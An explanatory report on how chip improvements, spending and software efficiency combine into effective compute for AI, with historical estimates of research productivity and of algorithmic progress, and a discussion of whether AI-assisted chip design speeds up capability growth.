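# How hardware and software progress interact in AI, and whether AI-assisted chip design changes when capabilities arrive

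## What hardware and software each contribute to AI capability

AI systems have become more capable because chips have improved, developers have bought more of them, and better software gets more out of each one. Human engineers designed those chips with some help from AI tools in recent years, and that help is growing. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its models had rewritten circuit code for a flagship graphics processor from the chip company AMD, improving its power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent to the factory. If AI now helps design the chips it runs on, do new capabilities arrive sooner than past trends suggest?

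Researchers compare a better chip with a better algorithm by expressing both as amounts of computation, or "compute".

### Measuring hardware

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI training chip in early 2025, cost about $30,000 and performed around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI. At that speed, an H100 running non-stop for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its purchase price.

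The usual measure of hardware progress is price-performance, which is speed divided by price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Epoch AI computes it for the whole market by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. That figure uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet. Real workloads fall short of the peak, partly because arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves.

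Training compute is used to build a model, and inference compute to run it. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, since a developer can copy the finished model freely, and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. Inference can replace training to some extent, because a model that reasons for longer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a model with a larger training run. In *GATE*, the equivalent training compute is C × ι^(1/m), where C is the actual training compute, ι is the factor by which inference grows, and m lies between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference makes a 10³⁰-FLOP model perform like a 10³¹-FLOP one. This substitution works only over a few factors of ten. Within that range, a chip built only for inference can make AI systems more capable. OpenAI (2026) unveiled such a chip, Jalapeño, in June with the chip company Broadcom.

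### Measuring software

Software has no natural unit, so researchers measure it by the compute it saves. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. This is often called "algorithmic progress", although better data may account for most of the gain. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference date. In an illustration from a forecasting framework published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would then equal 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

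The measure works less well for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model reaches a known level of capability with little compute, but distillation does not let a developer's largest training run exceed that level.

Researchers measure the effect of a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe training one model without the improvement and another with it, both using compute C, and then estimating the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C, so an improvement that raises performance as much as a fivefold larger training run has a gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques that developers add after the main training run,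 such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is usually worth less than a fivefold larger run, because extra training tends to help with a wide range of tasks.

The measured software gain also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a constant. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Such scale-dependent improvements are one reason hardware and software are hard to separate, because a developer who buys more chips will measure a larger software gain without having had a new idea. Individual gains also do not always multiply when combined.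 In the paper's small-scale tests, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together delivered 7.9-fold.

### How the factors combine

With these definitions, the effective compute available to a developer is a product of four factors:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × utilisation × software efficiency

Spending is the money that goes on chips. FLOP per dollar is price-performance multiplied by the number of seconds the chips run. Utilisation is a fraction below one, and software efficiency is a multiple of its level at the reference date. *GATE* uses a shorter version with no separate term for utilisation, in which a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars, where H is hardware efficiency and S is software efficiency. Doubling either one halves the cost.

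Suppose that in one year spending doubles, FLOP per dollar grows 1.5-fold, utilisation 1.1-fold and software efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 3 = 9.9. Because the logarithms of multiplied factors add, one way to divide the credit is by each factor's share of the total logarithm. In base 10, the four logarithms are 0.30, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.48, which sum to about 1.00. By this measure, software contributes 48% of the growth, spending 30%, better chips 18% and utilisation 4%. The percentage gains (100, 50, 10 and 200) can't be used this way because they add up to only 360%, while effective compute grows by 890%.

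Epoch AI applied this method to real training runs, splitting the growth of physical compute among faster chips, more chips and longer runs. It left out utilisation because this rose only about 1.1-fold a year in the few models with data.

Hardware and software gains also differ in when they take effect, which the formula leaves out. Better software gets more out of every chip a developer already owns, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips bought afterward.

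### The layers from factory to model

Many separate kinds of work stand behind the four factors. The table follows them from the manufacturing process to the training data.

| Layer | What happens | Counts as | Factor it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Chipmakers and their suppliers develop the methods and machines that print circuits on silicon | Hardware | FLOP per dollar |
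| Chip architecture | Engineers decide how much arithmetic, memory and networking the chip has, and how data moves between them | Hardware | FLOP per dollar, utilisation |
| RTL (register-transfer level) | Engineers write code that describes the chip's logic | Hardware | FLOP per dollar |
| Physical layout | Engineers and design tools place the circuits and route the wires | Hardware | FLOP per dollar |
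| Tape-out | The design team sends the finished design to the factory | Hardware | None directly; it fixes the design |
| Fabrication and packaging | The factory makes the chips, and packaging joins them to memory and other parts | Hardware | FLOP per dollar, and how many chips money can buy |
| Kernels | Programmers write small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular chip | Border | Utilisation |
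| Training algorithm | Researchers choose the model's structure and how it learns | Software | Software efficiency |
| Data | Researchers select, clean and generate what the model learns from | Software | Software efficiency |

Several companies usually share this work. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño AI chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and Celestica builds the server racks, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC manufactures the chip, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the process as TSMC's 3-nanometre one.

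Engineers began using AI in some layers of chip design earlier than in others. The AI design tools of the early 2020s mostly searched for better ways to place and wire circuits that engineers had already designed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Newer systems write RTL, operate the design software, read the results and try again, while engineers still define the architecture. Gains at the RTL layer are typically small and local. For example, OpenAI describes a redesign of one Jalapeño multiplier that took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. When circuits are smaller, more of them fit on the same silicon, which can raise FLOP per dollar.

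Kernels are harder to classify. They are code, and a developer can install a new one on a chip that is already in use. But a faster kernel performs the same training operations in less time rather than reducing their number, so it falls outside the definition of software progress given above.

The best-known examples compute attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. On typical hardware, the slow part is moving data to and from the chip's main memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that the FlashAttention kernels avoid much of this traffic by splitting the calculation into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip itself. They compute exact attention two to three times as fast as a standard implementation, but the speed-up depends on the chip, and older chips cannot use the 8-bit version.

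A better kernel can use more of a chip's peak speed. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, that peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports tests on a Blackwell chip in which the older FlashAttention-4 kernel reached at most about 1,583 trillion, or 70% of the peak. A new kernel reached 1,787 trillion on the same task, or 79%. But when each word could draw only on earlier words, the new kernel was 1.5% slower on the forward pass, the step that computes the model's output.

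Using a smaller number format requires changes to both hardware and software, so any division of the credit for the speedup is a convention. A chip can calculate faster if each number takes up fewer bits, but its circuits must support the format and the training method must tolerate the rounding. Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that training broke down when every linear layer, where most of the arithmetic happens, used 4 bits. Nvidia's researchers fixed this by keeping about 15% of the network in higher precision and changing how they scaled and rounded the numbers. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version.

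Number formats also complicate the measurement of price-performance. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling the speed by halving the bits shows no gain, whereas a plain count of FLOP would show a doubling.

Engineers use AI to work on both hardware and software. OpenAI's head of hardware told Tom's Hardware (*‘This is how AI should be used’*) that his team used Codex, the company's coding agent, in designing Jalapeño, and that AI also helped write and optimise its software kernels.

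### Feedback loops, one-off gains and faster rates

Once AI contributes to these layers, it can speed up its own improvement. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which this could happen. In the software loop, AI improves AI software, which yields better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chip design and manufacturing technology, which yields more compute for AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and more chips. Forethought expects delays to be shortest in the software loop (months) and longest in the chip-production loop (years).

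AI can raise effective compute once or make it grow faster. On a logarithmic graph of effective compute over time, steady growth is a straight line, which a one-off gain shifts upwards and a faster growth rate makes steeper. If AI-designed circuits gave all chips 14% more FLOP per dollar, effective compute would eventually be 14% higher than otherwise and stay that far ahead, growing at the old rate. The shift would take time because older chips remain in use. If instead FLOP per dollar in the worked example grew 1.65-fold a year rather than 1.5-fold, effective compute would be 10% ahead after one year, 61% after five and 159% after ten.

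(Researchers also speak of shifts and slopes on a different graph, which plots capability against training compute. There a steeper line means a scale-dependent improvement and says nothing directly about progress over time.)

OpenAI claims both a one-off gain and a faster rate of progress from its work with AMD. The one-off gain is 14%, but this does not mean 14% more FLOP per dollar, because it refers to the power, performance and area of the circuit design and not to the cost of a finished chip. The claim about the rate is that the work represents roughly a year of progress in less than five months. Getting one year's progress early shifts the trend line, but the line steepens only if the following years' progress comes early too.

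Better chips could help train models that design still better chips, creating a feedback loop. Forethought distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, from progress that keeps accelerating afterwards. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output.

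## The historical record of chip progress and the research behind it

Chips have improved at a nearly steady exponential rate for more than half a century, while chip companies have greatly increased their research spending to keep that rate up. Comparing the two trends gives an estimate of how much harder each further improvement becomes, which determines the strength of any feedback loop through chip design.

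### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the expected doubling time to two years. This became Moore's law, and chipmakers kept close to it for decades.

Shrinking transistors also used to make chips faster without making them hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues showed that if a transistor's size and voltage shrink together, the power used per unit of chip area stays the same. Engineers could therefore raise the clock speed (the number of steps a chip takes per second) with each generation. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes a roughly thousandfold rise in microprocessor performance between 1980 and 2010 to Moore's law and Dennard scaling together.

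Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size. Clock speeds levelled off at a few billion steps per second, but transistor counts kept rising. Chipmakers spent the extra transistors on more processor cores and later on specialised circuits. In a conference talk, Intel (2020) called the successive periods the megahertz, multi-core and architecture eras.

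After this change, a program ran much faster on a new chip only if it could do many calculations at once. Neural networks can do this because they mostly multiply matrices (large tables of numbers), so AI kept benefiting from new chips while much other software gained little.

### What a dollar and a watt now buy

AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI found that it rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the data cover so few chip generations, the 90% confidence interval for the overall growth rate runs from 36% to 66%.

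A comparison over a longer period gives nearly the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times more cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years.

These figures reflect profit margins as well as engineering. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times. But Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its own margin. A company that designs its own chips can avoid that margin, but this is a one-off saving.

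Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. The P100 draws up to 300 watts and the GB300 up to about 1,400, so performance per watt has risen roughly 40-fold, or about 50% a year. A data centre with a fixed power supply can therefore do far more computation with new chips, even if they are expensive.

### Where the gains came from

Transistor counts allow a rough split of the 200-fold gain. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon, or die, of 610 square millimetres. The GB300's processor has 208 billion, spread over two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. The number of transistors therefore rose about 14-fold, because density rose 5-fold and total area rose 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from how the transistors are used.

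Much of that remainder comes from matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers in response to one instruction, so the chip fetches fewer instructions and moves less data for the same amount of arithmetic. Somewhat higher clock speeds and other circuit changes also contribute.

| Source of the gain | Approximate factor, P100 to GB300 | Can chipmakers repeat it? |
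|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 5 | Yes, but each step is harder and more expensive |
| More silicon in each package | 2.6 | Yes, but cost and power use rise too |
| Matrix units and other circuit changes | 15 | Partly; the first switch to matrix units happens only once |
| Narrower number formats | Up to 4 | At most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then 1 |

The first three factors multiply to about 200. Epoch AI's measure does not count halving the bits as a gain, so the fourth factor is additional. In a plain count of operations, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises the total to about 800. Most of that total came from circuits and number formats, where the largest steps are hard to repeat.

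Much of the latest generation's speedup came from extra silicon. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell chip is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100, but it has two large dies where the H100 has one, so each die is only about 12% faster. TSMC makes both chips on closely related processes. Adding dies improves price-performance only if cost grows more slowly than speed.

### Faster chips and heavier software

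The Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory, and many programs of the time would not fit on their machines without intensive tuning, according to lecture slides from MIT (2024). Faster chips removed the need for such tuning. In IEEE Spectrum, the computer scientist Charles Leiserson and two colleagues at MIT describe how programmers began to take shortcuts, such as adapting a full speech recogniser to detect only "yes" and "no". If each layer of reused code is 80% as efficient as custom code, twenty layers make a program nearly 100 times slower.

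Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, describes programmers trading performance for qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance. The resulting software needed more computing power, which gave customers a reason to buy the next chip, and those sales helped pay for more research. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify ever more research, even as each advance took more effort.

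AI researchers benefited from a similar cycle that they had not started. Video games created a mass market for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker uses this history as her main example of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than competing ideas.

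Most of the necessary algorithms were decades old by then. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. But ordinary processors passed data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which made networks with many layers impractical to train. The specialised AI computers that companies built in the 1980s were mostly for programs based on logical rules, and later neural-network chips had no consumer market to support them. GPUs greatly reduced the hardware needed. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

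Hooker's history also shows why it is hard to divide credit between hardware and software. Backpropagation was a software idea, but it contributed little until the right chips arrived, so its gains belong partly to the hardware. Unsuitable hardware can also hold new ideas back. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips. Nobody can observe how many such ideas would have succeeded on other hardware, and building a chip to find out is expensive. In 2019, developing a new generation typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years.

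### The speed that software leaves unused

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) that as miniaturisation slows, more of the gains in computing will have to come from software, algorithms and specialised hardware. Their best-known example is a four-line program in the programming language Python that multiplies two matrices. Rewriting it in C, a faster language, made it 47 times as fast, and tuning it fully for the processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the original, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*.

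Schardl (2023), a co-author of the paper, gives a step-by-step version in an MIT course. The times come from separate measurements, so they do not match the paper's exactly. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | 3.3 |
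| Loops run in parallel | 3.0 | 18 |
| Work divided into smaller blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Compiler uses vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Programmer chooses the vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The total speed-up is about 53,000-fold. All the versions do essentially the same arithmetic, so the gain comes from using more of the processor's peak capacity, from less than 0.001% to about 42%. Perfect code could be at most 2.4 times as fast as the fastest version.

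AI developers can't expect gains of this size, because they don't train large models with naive Python loops, and their best attention kernels can already use most of a chip's peak speed. Leiserson and colleagues also expected software gains to be uneven and to diminish, unlike the regular improvements of Moore's law.

### How much research Moore's law needed

Bloom and colleagues measured the research behind Moore's law by adding up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM, they counted R&D spending in proportion to the share of the firm's patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men in the United States to get the number of skilled workers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

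The number of researchers working to improve chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years, or 35% a year continuously compounded (41% from one year to the next). Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Since the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

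To measure how quickly research gets harder, they use an equation in which A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

The parameter β measures diminishing returns. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep chips improving at a constant exponential rate forever. If β is positive, every advance makes the next equal percentage gain harder, and S must grow to keep the rate steady. For the right-hand side to stay constant, S has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, so:

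β = growth rate of S ÷ growth rate of A = 6.8 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.2

With this value, each doubling of the transistor count raises the research effort needed for the next one by about 15%, since 2^0.2 is 1.15. Over the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, these increases compound to roughly the 18-fold growth that Bloom and colleagues measured.

Ideas for chips have therefore become harder to find, but hardware has unusually mild diminishing returns. Research productivity fell faster for chips (6.8% a year) than for the US economy as a whole (5.3%), but chips also advanced much further. They went through a doubling every two years, each slightly harder than the last. The economy's productivity grows about 1.5% a year, so one doubling takes nearly half a century. Bloom and colleagues put β for the whole economy at 3.4, which means each doubling of productivity makes the next require more than ten times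 the research effort. Chips had the lowest β of all the cases with falling research productivity.

Some economists doubt that steady exponential growth is the right benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* comments on an earlier version of the research, which put the increase in effort at 25-fold. It points out that the later researchers were doubling a density already 32 million times that of 1970, so each researcher had become far more productive when measured by transistors added. This objection applies more to the phrase "harder to find" than to the estimate of β, which already accounts for the size of those gains.

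### How far to trust the estimate

The value of β depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure of research, which includes only the semiconductor-related work at each firm, grew 8-fold, and their broadest grew 26-fold. Dividing these measures' growth rates by 35% gives values of β between 0.14 and 0.22, so the conclusion that returns diminish slowly holds for both.

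The treatment of capital is a more serious problem. R&D money also buys equipment and materials, so, as the OECD notes, the effective number of researchers is not a headcount. Dividing R&D spending by wages counts a dollar spent on computers as if it had hired a fraction of a person, even though a dollar now buys far more computing power than it used to. If that computing power helped the research, true inputs grew faster than 6.8% a year and β is higher. If they grew at 14% a year, for example, β would be 0.4.

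Chip research also needs test wafers, new materials and machines for printing circuits. An AI system can take over an engineer's calculations without supplying any of these, so it may achieve less than an equal increase in total R&D spending did in the past. Advances in other fields, such as materials science, also contributed to chip progress. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help would raise research productivity and so can't explain its fall. Without that help, though, chip research might have faced a higher β.

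In the short run, adding researchers may also produce a less than proportional increase in ideas. Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, but they acknowledge that a sudden doubling could lead to duplicated work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. This effect is hard to measure from the historical record because research effort grew steadily, and it matters more if AI adds a great deal of research labour at once.

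Physical limits could make the historical value of β a poor guide to the future. Bloom and colleagues' chip data end in 2014, and they assumed a constant rate of progress throughout. If density now grew at 20% a year while research effort still grew at 6.8%, β would be 0.34. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, describes a limit that gets steadily harder to push against, and cautiously bets on another 20 years of slowing growth. AI price-performance has recently grown 49% a year, but much of that growth came from sources other than smaller transistors, so it doesn't rule out such a slowdown.

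### Computers have helped to design chips before

Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of its first microprocessor, the 4004, released in 1971, largely by hand. In the 1980s electronic design automation software spread through the industry, and engineers used it to simulate circuits, place components and route the wires between them. By the end of the decade they could also write register-transfer level (RTL) code and have a program turn it into a network of logic gates. Engineers could not design a modern chip with billions of transistors without such tools.

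Automated chip design tools created a weak feedback loop, because they helped design the chips in the computers they ran on, and faster computers could handle larger designs. But transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, and research effort kept rising. Automating a large part of chip design was therefore not enough to visibly accelerate progress.

Without these tools, progress might well have slowed as chips became too complex for people to manage, so this precedent doesn't show that the tools had little effect. The historical trend already includes the effect of past automation, and some of the benefit of AI tools may likewise help sustain that trend. A forecaster who adds the whole benefit to the old growth rate could count some of it twice.

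Transistor density is also a poor measure of design quality, because it depends mainly on the manufacturing process. AI designers could increase the performance of each transistor without changing density, as the move to matrix units did.

Earlier tools also left people to choose the architecture, write the RTL and decide what to try next. As software took over some tasks, the remaining human work limited how fast design could proceed. Today's AI design tools do more of that work. A system that could do all of it, including research on manufacturing, would have no close historical precedent. The history of design automation is weak evidence about such a system because it is a single case with no comparison group.

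Bloom and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of how AI could change the trend by adding research effort. If AI doubled research effort once, and effort then grew at its old rate, chips would at first improve twice as fast. The advantage would fade slowly because β is small, and progress would still be about a third faster after ten years. To double the pace permanently, research effort would have to grow by 13.6% a year instead of 6.8%.

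Even the initial doubling of the pace assumes that extra effort is fully productive. *GATE* assumes much weaker returns to additional spending. With its central value of 0.14 for those returns, doubling world spending on hardware research, which it puts at roughly $100 billion a year, would speed up hardware progress by about 10%.

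## Statistical estimates of how much AI progress came from hardware and how much from software

While chips improved, AI developers also bought more of them and wrote better software, so researchers can't tell from chip progress alone how much each factor contributed to AI progress. They have tried to separate the contributions by comparing the release dates, training compute and performance of existing models. Some track how the compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time, and others fit an equation in which software efficiency grows over time.

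### Compute needed for a fixed score

The simpler method is to choose a level of performance, find the least compute any model needed to reach it at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. They then trained newer networks and measured how much compute each one needed to match that accuracy.

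By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. The compute required had halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Most of the saving came from EfficientNet needing 22 times fewer passes through the training images. Each pass also took half as much arithmetic.

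The exact figure depends on small choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The rate also differs between tasks. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

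The choice of target score affects the estimates even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves in less than one month. Early networks can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so newer software appears to save little. They might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard score, which makes nearly all the progress appear to come from software.

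Hernandez and Brown think their estimate of a 44-fold gain is too low because it counts progress only after a model first reached AlexNet's score. Methods from before 2012 might have needed far more compute than AlexNet to reach that score, and the estimate leaves out that reduction.

Researchers can also apply the method to prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. But a price can fall because software improves, chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, so this figure doesn't separate the contributions of hardware and software.

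### Adding time to a scaling law

The other method uses all the available models, not just the most efficient ones at a single score. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added terms that shrink the error as time passes:

L = E + (A ÷ N^p) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^q) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

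| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text |
| E | The loss that would remain with unlimited size and data |
| N | The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model |
| D | The amount of training data, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
| A, B | Constants that set how much loss comes from limited size and limited data |
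| p, q | How quickly the loss falls as N and D grow |
| Y, Y₀ | The model's publication date and a reference year |
| a, b | How quickly better software shrinks each part of the loss |

Because of the time terms, the later of two models with the same size and data has a lower loss, as if it had more parameters and more data. One year of software progress reduces the data term as much as multiplying D by e^(b/q) would, so effective data grows by that factor every year. Effective size grows by e^(a/p) per year.

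Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

growth rate of software efficiency = a/p + b/q

For example, if effective size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months. Because the exponents p and q are in the denominators, underestimating them makes software progress look too fast.

### Sharing the credit between factors

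Researchers can use the fitted equation to predict the performance of combinations that nobody tried, such as a 2012 design with the compute of 2023. These predictions let them ask how much of the improvement from one model to another came from each factor. The answer depends on the order in which the factors change. Suppose a developer gets more compute and better software, with these benchmark scores:

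| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| **Old compute** | 20 | 30 |
| **New compute** | 40 | 70 |

The total gain is 50 points. If compute changes first, it adds 20 points and software then adds 30. If software changes first, it adds 10 points and compute then adds 40. Twenty of the 50 points require both changes, so they count toward whichever factor changes second.

The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. Compute gets (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30 points, or 60% of the gain, and software gets (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points, or 40%. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

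This amounts to splitting the 20 joint points equally. The equal split is a convention, and another reasonable rule could give different percentages. In the studies of AI progress, the scores for the untried combinations come from the fitted equation, so any error in the equation also affects the shares.

### Results for images and text up to 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation of this kind to more than a hundred image-recognition models. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In a summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), they attribute about 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

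The split behind those averages shifted over time. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 network, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later and much larger network.

Ho and colleagues studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on standard texts mostly from Wikipedia. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. The preprint's 95% confidence interval for this halving time was 5 to 14 months. The published version's 90% interval was 2 to 22 months, or a gain of 1.5× to 64× a year.

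Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that better software had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore contributed 42% of the growth in effective compute, and physical compute 58%.

In their Shapley analysis, Ho and colleagues also attribute most of the performance gains to scale, with 60–95% coming from larger models and more data and 5–40% from better algorithms. Algorithms account for about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, but only 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, and its share fell mainly because developers increased compute so quickly.

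The 22,000-fold figure is less certain than the finding that scale contributed more. No two models in the data show an efficiency gap that large. Gundlach and colleagues tested key innovations from the period in small training runs and could account for less than a 10-fold gain, partly because some improvements depend on scale.

### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

The studies of 2022 and 2024 treated all developers as if they had equally good software at any given date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They collected scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

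log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), and using it keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The company effect captures a developer's lasting advantage, such as better data, better engineering or a strong "teacher" model to learn from. The remainder is what is specific to a single model.

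Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The last period's effect is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period was equivalent to 0.69 ÷ 0.79 = 0.88 powers of ten, or about 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year.

That rate was not steady. The middle period's effect was 0.70, so all of the measured gain came between the first period and the middle one. Among the ten major developers, the gain was only about 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

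A Shapley analysis by Mertens and colleagues attributes 32% of the differences in score across all models to compute and leaves 47% unexplained. Company effects explain 14–18%, or up to 34% when the major developers' models are split by size. Shared progress explains 3–10%.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they can't be read as shares of progress over time. The models span less than three years, which gave shared progress little time to create differences between them, but their training compute varies more than a thousandfold.

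Compute efficiency varies widely between companies and within them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and that Microsoft gets 60 times as much. Within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models are at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth.

Compute matters more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer of their last. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, enough to explain the whole rise in the score.

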